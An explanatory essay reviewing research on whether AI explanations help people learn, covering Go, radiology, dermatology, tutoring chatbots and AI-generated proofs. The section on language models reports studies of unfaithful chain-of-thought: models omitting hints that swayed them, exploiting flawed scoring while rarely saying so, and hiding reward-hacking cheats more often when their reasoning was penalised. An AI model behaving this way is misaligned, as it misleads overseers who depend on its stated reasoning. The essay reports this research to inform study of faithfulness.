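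In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). How much people over-relied on the AI changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations had looked useless in some earlier experiments because they didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer may have made a reasonable decision about where to put their effort.

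Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from explanations on a task where readers could check them. They gave 80 students ten questions from the American law school admission test, which ask about the logic of a short passage. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. Each row of the table describes 20 students:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
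|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more of its correct answers and also recovered from more of its errors. They were the only group to do better than the AI itself. A reader can check in the passage whether an argument rests on confusing a cause with a coincidence, but on the visual puzzles, readers would have had to turn a paragraph of text back into shapes. When Cohen and colleagues compared kinds of advice on those puzzles, students who read the AI's rationales recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw its probabilities, although the differences between the groups fell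 just short of statistical significance.

This contrast supports Fok and Weld, but not conclusively, because the two tasks used different AI models as well as different kinds of problem, and each group made only 80 decisions on wrong answers. The paper also reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy on the law school questions, so one of them is probably a copying error. The 24-point gain in accuracy over the bare answer is still large enough to take seriously.

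People can also learn from results when to trust an AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked which of the studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they had both, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

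That pattern makes sense, because people who see the right answer can learn which kinds of explanation go with errors. But only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no study had varied only the feedback. Alufaisan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still brought no clear gain, which counts against a simple version of the idea.

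### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that tell people more about the AI and its reliability and those that make people consider the evidence themselves. The best-known experiment of the second kind is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

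People in these groups accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which helps explain why few products use such designs.

Thinking first can make decisions worse when the AI is much better than the person. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, as the Lebanese chess players often did against a much stronger adviser. Recovery rises, but agreement may fall. If the AI is right half the time, a one-point gain in recovery offsets a one-point loss in agreement, but if it is right 95 per cent of the time, offsetting the same loss takes a 19-point gain. A hospital or company that wants the best decision today from a very accurate AI may do better without a think-first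 design. One that wants its staff to stay competent has a reason to use one anyway, since the chess students who couldn't reveal the best move before choosing learned more.

### What this means for the Go result

None of these experiments refutes the claim that professional Go players learned more from evaluations and variations than from AlphaGo's moves alone. Nearly all of them measured how well people performed with an AI's help, while the Go studies measured how well players performed without it. Explanations can't improve the play of a professional who copies every move of a superhuman program, but they might help that player find good moves alone later.

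The experiments also had little chance of detecting learning. Go professionals have studied with their programs for years, but Berger and colleagues found that a typical study had one session with about 30 decisions and no feedback. Of the ten studies that did give feedback, only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed from one decision to the next.

But the experiments do rule out a broad interpretation of the Go result, that people decide better whenever an AI reveals more of its reasoning. Studying with a Go program differs from reading most of the explanations in these experiments. Players can test a doubtful variation within seconds. They also usually choose their own moves before consulting the program, and their income depends on getting better. A screener with a stack of proposals and a confidently written explanation has no quick way to test the argument and little reason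 to spend time on it.

Even Go players may be less protected than this suggests. A program can show that a move works in one position, but the player still has to decide why it works, and can be as overconfident about that explanation as the fashion company's staff were about their algorithm.

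## Do the findings from board games hold in medicine?

Doctors have learned to recognise new signs with the help of medical AI, but in the clearest cases researchers first worked out which signs the AI might have been using and then taught them to the doctors. In a large experiment, seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Highlighting the part of an image that influenced the AI has helped in some studies but not in others. Doctors who use an AI regularly may also get worse at working without it, though the best-known evidence for this is a single study without a comparison group.

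### How medicine differs from Go

A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic AI can't assume that the AI is right, as a Go professional can with KataGo. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists. The AI assessed chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of them, but less accurately than the rest. The radiologists could also use information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

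The researchers measured accuracy as the chance of assigning a higher probability of a condition to a random patient who has it than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' scored 0.88. Doctors therefore have something to add to the AI's judgement, while a Go player who averaged their opinion with KataGo's would almost certainly end up with a worse judgement than KataGo's alone.

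Medical AI also gives doctors less to explore. A Go program can show possible sequences of moves, and a player can take a stone off the board and run the program again. An image-recognition network turns a picture into a probability without predicting any sequence of events, and the hospital tools in these studies gave radiologists no way to alter a scan and run it again.

Feedback may be the largest difference between board games and medicine. A game of Go ends with a winner, but most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only by imaging, chest surgery or autopsy. Where a better test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition, so they never learn whether many of the others have it. The researchers therefore measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of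 five experienced chest specialists. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who disagrees with an AI could rarely find out which of them was right.

Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, yet the number of radiologists is growing. Most approved tools provide advice to a doctor, who makes the final decision and so has to decide what to do when that advice differs from their own judgment.

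### What radiologists do when an AI disagrees with them

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a ten-month observational study of 40 radiologists diagnosing more than 1,000 cases at an American teaching hospital. The radiologists worked in three departments, which looked for lung cancer, looked for breast cancer, and estimated children's bone age, a measure of how far the skeleton has matured. Each department had an AI tool that did well in published tests but gave no reasons for its results.

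The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, much as Go professionals usually choose a move before consulting a program. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from their opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed, and the difference left them less certain.

Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses in response to their AI tool, which drew circles around possible nodules, small lumps that can be early cancers. The radiologists zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist found three circles he hadn't expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two marked spots as ordinary bone.

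The breast radiologists usually dismissed the AI's marks after a brief look. They each had more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and the tool often marked tissue they considered harmless. One complained that it had marked some calcium deposits but not others, although "they all look identical to me". The bone-age radiologists had only an X-ray of the child's hand and a textbook with one standard picture for each year of age. When the tool reported an age such as 11 years and 8 months, they looked at the same pictures again and learned nothing new. The tool's algorithm could have shown which parts of the hand mattered most, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

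The lung radiologists did something like a counterfactual query, except that they examined the scan, whereas a Go player queries the program. They could determine whether a circled spot was a nodule without learning why the AI had circled it. This works when the AI points out something specific that the doctor has other evidence about, but an estimate of 11 years and 8 months doesn't point out anything specific to check.

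*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that if doctors can understand how an AI reaches its recommendations, they can weigh them against their own judgement and improve their practice. The lung department's experience suggests that doctors can do some of this even with an opaque tool, if they have time and detailed images. But Lebovitz and colleagues recorded what radiologists did, not what happened to their patients, so the lung radiologists may have changed correct diagnoses, and the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool. One breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI hadn't marked, which a colleague then judged harmless. The AI was probably right, but only the patient's later health could confirm that.

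### Why accurate predictions didn't help

Agarwal and colleagues measured what Lebovitz and colleagues could not, by giving radiologists the X-rays of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Beforehand, they had read about the AI's accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output. For each condition, they estimated its probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

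The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. On average, however, the estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdicts, whereas the clinical history brought them 4 per cent closer. The predictions made estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but made estimates worse for those who had confidently ruled a condition out.

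To explain this, the researchers used a more flexible version of Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = (own odds)^*d* × (likelihood ratio)^*b*.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own opinion but too little to the AI's prediction, since *b* was below 1. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

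Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 40 per cent chance of having it. Taken by itself, the prediction multiplies the odds by six. The radiologist has noticed a faint shadow, but she knows from the notes that the patient has an old scar there, so she puts the chance at 5 per cent. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its prediction adds no new information and she should stay at 5 per cent. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 24 per cent. If she also gives it only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), her estimate rises to about 11 per cent, which is still too high.

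Underweighting the AI's advice therefore limits the damage in this case. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person who makes only that mistake still does better with the AI than without it. The advice can become harmful when the person counts the same evidence twice.

This gives doctors a reason to want more than a score. It applies much less to Go, where a professional can replace their own estimate with the program's win rate. A doctor who wants to combine their own estimate with the AI's has to know whether both rest on the same evidence, and a probability doesn't show that. A picture highlighting the shadow might have helped the radiologist in the example, but the experiment didn't test this.

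In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in four sessions, with at least two weeks before they saw a patient again. The AI's prediction changed their estimates while it was on the screen, but didn't affect their estimates for the same patient in later sessions. The researchers checked this to make sure that memory wasn't distorting their comparisons. The result also suggests that people learn little from a probability alone, even about the case it describes, although the radiologists had no particular reason to remember it.

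Given these errors, the researchers calculated that most cases would be best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar proposal with the physician Eric Topol for a clear division of work between radiologists and AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Such a division might produce better diagnoses now, but radiologists who never saw the AI's answers could not learn from them. Agarwal and colleagues also found that many more patients would benefit from a joint diagnosis if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, which is an argument for training them to do so.

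Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the evidence on doctors' errors comes from relatively narrow tools, and that newer systems that look for many conditions at once, such as his own company's, might work differently with doctors. The AI in the experiment also saw only the X-ray. An AI that also read the patient's notes would remove part of the radiologists' advantage, making medicine a little more like Go, where the player and the AI see the same board.

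### Does it help to show doctors more?

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of presenting the same AI's output. In the study, 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, sorted pictures of pigmented skin growths into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with the AI's help.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when they saw the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw only the probability that the growth was malignant, or a set of similar pictures with known diagnoses. They took 16.5 seconds to use the similar pictures, compared with 4.6 for the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer of the pictures as time went on.

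The list of seven probabilities contained the AI's answer, so participants could gain just by picking the highest. The result therefore doesn't establish that doctors, like Go players, benefit from seeing the alternatives and their scores. Showing similar pictures came closer to giving reasons, because people had to compare them with the case and draw their own conclusion, but that version did not help.

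The seven probabilities were also harmful when they were wrong. In another test, with 155 people, the researchers altered some of the probabilities to favour an incorrect diagnosis. This turned a median gain of 9.5 percentage points into a loss of 6.3, and misled experts as well as everyone else.

An explanation might protect doctors by revealing that an AI is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary AI and some from one deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw highlights on the patient's chest X-ray marking the areas that had influenced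 the AI. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

| AI | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased AI made clinicians much less accurate, and the highlighted X-rays undid little of the harm. The 95 per cent interval for their benefit runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat but almost certainly did not give full protection. To catch the bias, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease, and many did not know that an AI could be biased in this way.

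Highlighting worked better in a 2024 study by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues. Factory workers checked electronic products for defects, and radiologists checked chest X-rays for signs of lung disease. Everyone saw an AI's score, and half also saw a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the score. The heatmaps raised accuracy by about eight percentage points for the factory workers and about five for the radiologists.

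Heatmaps suit these tasks because a spot on the lung or a scratch is in a particular place, and someone who knows where to look can often see whether it is there. The lung radiologists in the American hospital had the same advantage. A heatmap is less useful for finding the cause of breathing failure, because the clinician may look at the right area and still not know which disease caused the change. Senoner and colleagues measured performance with the heatmaps, so their results don't show whether anyone got better at finding defects without them.

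Written explanations are harder to check. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) gave 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each recording and then gave a reason. Its diagnoses were correct 70 per cent of the time. A cardiologist had secretly written the reasons and made eight of the 20 wrong or not quite relevant.

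The doctors rated the correct explanations only slightly higher than the faulty ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few cases, they may have been better at telling the two apart than the experiment could show. Higher ratings were associated with more changes of diagnosis, both from wrong to right and, less clearly, from right to wrong. But convincing explanations may not have caused these changes, because doctors may rate an explanation higher after changing their minds.

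The residents rated the explanations higher than the specialists did. The residents' trust in AI also rose significantly over the session, while the specialists' trust did not. Less experienced doctors have the most to learn from explanations, and in this study they were also the most ready to believe them. Cabitza and colleagues did not report whether the explanations made diagnoses more accurate overall.

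### Turning an AI's clues into lessons

Two teams used a network's behaviour to find something worth teaching and then tested people without the AI. Tschandl and colleagues started with pigmented actinic keratosis, a diagnosis that people often miss. Years of sun exposure cause these growths, which can turn into cancer. Heatmaps showed that the network's attention fell more on the skin around the growth for this diagnosis than for others. The ratio of attention outside the growth to attention inside it was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the other diagnoses.

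The heatmaps did not show which feature of the surrounding skin the network used. The researchers suggested it was sun damage, which is always present around these growths because sunlight causes them. They guessed that doctors overlook this damage because they concentrate on the growth.

They tested the idea on 189 medical students with no previous training in skin cancer. After a 30-minute lecture, the students diagnosed the lesions in 25 pictures. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and they took the same test again. The share of actinic keratoses they diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent.

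The scores suggest that the clue helped students tell the diagnoses apart. If they had simply answered "actinic keratosis" more often, they should have lost marks on other diagnoses. Six of the 25 pictures showed actinic keratoses, and the improvement on those six would raise the total score by about 3.6 percentage points. The total rose by just under four, so the students lost nothing overall on the other pictures.

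The size of the benefit is less certain. The students saw the same pictures twice within a short time, and the researchers describe no group that took the test again without the clue. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the pictures again, or from hearing the lecturer name the diagnosis. The students also took the second test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long they remembered what they had learned.

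Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, chose a task that eye specialists could not do at all, which was to tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. A network can do this. The answer has no medical use because the doctor already knows it, but the task suits an experiment because the patient's records give the right answer for every photograph. This avoids the problem of missing diagnoses that affects studies of chest X-rays.

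The researchers trained a network on the task and made pictures of what seemed to influence it. They used these pictures to come up with 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They then measured each one in 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences, where chance alone would have produced fewer than one on average. When they tested the nine in another 400 photographs, five were significant again. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered a larger share of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

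Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling male from female eyes, and no better than 31 people without medical training. After brief training on the new features, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, they learned features that people had described in words and checked against independent data.

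The checks confirm that these differences exist in patients' eyes, but not that the network uses them, so the lesson might not accurately explain the network's decisions. This matters less for teaching, because an ophthalmologist needs a sign that is true of patients, and an inaccurate explanation of the network can still lead researchers to one. An accurate explanation could also be useless to a doctor if the network relied on a quirk of how hospitals take photographs.

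The testing is essential because people easily believe explanations that sound right. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, describes the hope that AI will uncover real medical relationships that nobody knew about, but also includes a warning from the history of surgery. Doctors long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they reasoned that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

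In both studies, researchers examined many of the network's decisions, proposed an explanation and turned it into a short lesson for the learners. Go professionals did much of this work themselves, because they could test an idea on the program in seconds. Doing the same would be much harder for a busy doctor who can't query the tool and may never find out what happened to the patients.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

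The studies of radiologists and skin specialists mostly show what happens while the AI is available. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance in the three months before and the three months after the AI's introduction.

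Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

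This result is worrying, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have produced some of it. Such a change would also help explain why doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. These systems usually increase the number of adenomas doctors find, so either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it.

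Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when none appeared. If so, they might recover quickly after working without it for a while. To find out, researchers could introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first and regularly give doctors at every centre the same recorded examinations to assess without help.

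Something like this dependence also appeared in the American hospital. When the AI's results failed to load for one lung scan, the radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the case aside while she waited. She then reluctantly wrote her report without the results. She had good reason to want them, because the tool sometimes found nodules she had missed, and her reluctance doesn't show that she had become a worse radiologist.

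The lung radiologists searched the whole scan themselves before they saw the AI's circles, a protection the colonoscopy doctors lacked. In colonoscopy, the AI's marks appear during the search. The doctor can easily check each mark, which should improve assisted performance, but gets less practice at finding growths unprompted, like the chess students who could reveal the best move before choosing their own.

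## Do language models that explain themselves close the gap?

Language models can explain their answers, and people sometimes solve a problem better on their own after discussing it with a model. But these explanations often leave out what influenced the answer. In a large school experiment, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than students who practised without one. In mathematics, AI now proves theorems that no one had been able to prove, and a computer can confirm such a proof long before anyone understands why the theorem is true.

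### What a model can now tell people

A radiologist couldn't ask a hospital tool why it had circled one spot and ignored another. People watching AlphaGo couldn't ask it why it chose a move either, because its networks produced only moves and probabilities. A large language model produces text, one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on everything written so far. Many recent models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the answer depends partly on that working. A model can also explain an answer after giving it, but that explanation can't have influenced the answer.

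Users can also ask follow-up questions in two ways. If a model recommends a drug for a 70-year-old patient, a doctor can ask whether it would recommend the same drug at 40, or can change the age and resubmit the case. Resubmitting the case shows what the model does, like taking a stone off the board in Go. Asking yields only the model's prediction of what it would do, which may be wrong. In 2023 Yanda Chen and others tested how well explanations predict a model's behaviour. People read a model's explanation of one answer and worked out what it implied for related questions, and these predictions were compared with the model's actual answers. The predictions were often wrong, and more plausible explanations did not lead to better ones.

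An explanation meant to teach can be judged by whether it is faithful to how the model made its decision, whether the learner understands it, and whether the learner later decides better without the model. It can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a chess model might sacrifice its queen because the position resembles thousands of games it has seen, then write that it did so because the enemy king was exposed. If the king really was exposed, a player can learn something true from this unfaithful explanation. Similarly, eye specialists learned real differences between male and female eyes from pictures that may have misrepresented how the network worked. Faithfulness matters most when the learner has no other way to check the reason.

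### What models leave out

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a sentence added, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the cue probably swayed it, and a faithful explanation would mention the professor. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, compared models trained to write long chains of thought with ordinary ones. A version of Google's Gemini trained this way mentioned the cue in 54 per cent of the cases where it switched its answer, while an ordinary version did so in 14 per cent.

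Later in 2025, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The test used six kinds of hint, ranging from a user's suggestion to a message implying that the model had obtained the answer without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

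In a second experiment, the Anthropic team trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the scoring, which rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time, and it often wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead.

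With disclosure rates like these, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue tells a reader little about whether the cue swayed the answer. Suppose a cue sways 20 per cent of answers, and the chain of thought mentions it in a quarter of those cases. Among the answers that don't mention the cue, about 16 per cent were swayed by it.

These tests probably make written reasoning look less useful to a learner than it is, because a model can follow the professor's suggestion without working anything out. In 2025 Emmons and others at Google DeepMind argued that a model is much less able to hide its reasoning when it needs the written steps to reach the answer. Dhoot repeated their experiment with 11 models from six families. The models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely used hints that required calculation without showing the work. A learner usually most wants to see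 how a strong model handles the hard part, which is the part the model is most likely to write down. Even so, the model may have picked its starting idea without writing anything, and a stronger model may be able to do more of its reasoning unwritten.

Training can make omissions more common. Models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions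 became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs track the number of cheats, for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

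A company could run into the same problem if it trained a model to write reasons people like. The proposal screeners found it hard to resist written rationales on matters of opinion. Rewarding a model for pleasing readers like them would strongly encourage persuasive writing but do little to make the model report what actually determined its decisions.

### What people can do after talking to a model

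*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025), by Quan Shi and others, tested how well people could use a model's explanations after they lost access to the model. The 118 participants discussed a programming or mathematics problem with one of several models, then had to write the solution alone. People generally did better after talking to a model that was better at such problems, but some models helped much more or much less than their own scores predicted. Shi and others conclude that developers would have to train models specifically to transfer knowledge to people.

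The experiment is closer to a test of learning than most experiments on explained advice, because participants had to understand a plan well enough to carry it out. But they carried it out on the problem they had just discussed, which they could do without being able to plan a solution to the next problem.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) tested longer-lasting learning. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics over four sessions and took an exam without help after each one. Some practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot or a tutor version, which gave hints and avoided giving away the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with correct solutions and advice on common mistakes.

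| Help during practice | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from its mistakes, but the students also did less of the work themselves. They didn't think they had learned less. The tutor version, which was given correct solutions and hints from teachers, prevented the harm but still didn't measurably raise exam scores above those of students who had only their books.

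An AI tutor did better in a physics course at Harvard. In 2025 Kestin, Miller and others reported that 194 students learned one topic in class and another at home from the tutor. On tests after each lesson, the typical gain from the tutor was more than twice the gain from the class, and students spent less time with the tutor. The instructors had written out the solutions for the tutor and told it to go through them one step at a time. Part of the difference from the Turkish results may be that the Harvard study compared the tutor with a class, whereas the Turkish students without a chatbot practised on their own.

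Both tutors relied on solutions that teachers had written, so these experiments don't test whether a model can teach something that only the model has worked out.

### Proofs that came without an explanation

Mathematicians now face that situation regularly. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small checking program accepts or rejects each step. If the checker accepts the proof and the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, the theorem is true even if no one understands the argument.

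On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. One of the results with a Lean proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros still in question lie on a single line, and the model proved that none lies beyond a certain distance from it. Nobody had previously been able to rule out even a narrow strip of fixed width.

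Every paper gave mathematicians an argument as well as an answer. But only ten of the results came with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of what the model had tried. For the rest, mathematicians could see the approach that worked but not the ones that failed, much as with AlphaGo's game records.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from two months before the release, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that authors help others absorb a proof by describing their insights and false starts, and that current AI tools are opaque about theirs. He also calls the tools' record on writing up proofs "decidedly mixed". They often spend pages on trivial steps and rush through the new idea.

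Better writing might not solve this. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled and where readers should slow down. Tao thinks an AI can remove these signs, making the text easy to read but hard to learn from. As a student, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. That is one mathematician's experience, but it agrees with the chess experiment, in which students learned more when they had to find a move before seeing the explanation.

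OpenAI changed its approach with its next release. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced three more results and described the manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand them. One result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic problems. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI asked three specialists to lead efforts to check, study and explain it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the conjecture.

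### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge published no paper to explain it. He said a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

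*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Anyone can inspect every step of the proof, but if nobody can see which steps matter, access to them teaches as little as access to the numbers in Leela Zero's network. A mathematician can even delete an assumption and see where the proof fails, which is a kind of counterfactual query. But in a proof this long, thousands of lines might fail, and the list of failures wouldn't show which of them was important.

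On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempted proof of the same theorem by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. People could read this one, but it was wrong. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. A reader could have followed Masullo's reasoning for hundreds of pages and formed a false belief about why the theorem holds.

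An AI's written proof can mislead in another way, even when the theorem is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the written proof and the Lean proof didn't correspond. Someone who studies the written version may therefore be learning an argument that the computer never checked. This is a failure of faithfulness, but a mathematician can detect it by comparing the two texts line by line, since both are public. Comparing a model's stated reasons with whatever influenced its output requires looking inside the model.

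### What have mathematicians learned so far?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that standard, Alpöge's code isn't yet a proof. The dispute is partly over the word "proof". Knowing that a theorem is true is useful by itself, because mathematicians can rely on it and stop looking for counterexamples. They had already proved many results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally. But mathematicians can use a theorem without having learned how to prove the next one.

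Some specialists did learn from the October papers straight away. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer saw the point at once because he already knew the trick and only had to learn where else it worked. A reader who didn't know the trick would have had to pick it out from the routine steps.

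In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has "no doubt" that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in all 372 solutions, if and when they understood them. But Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can absorb them.

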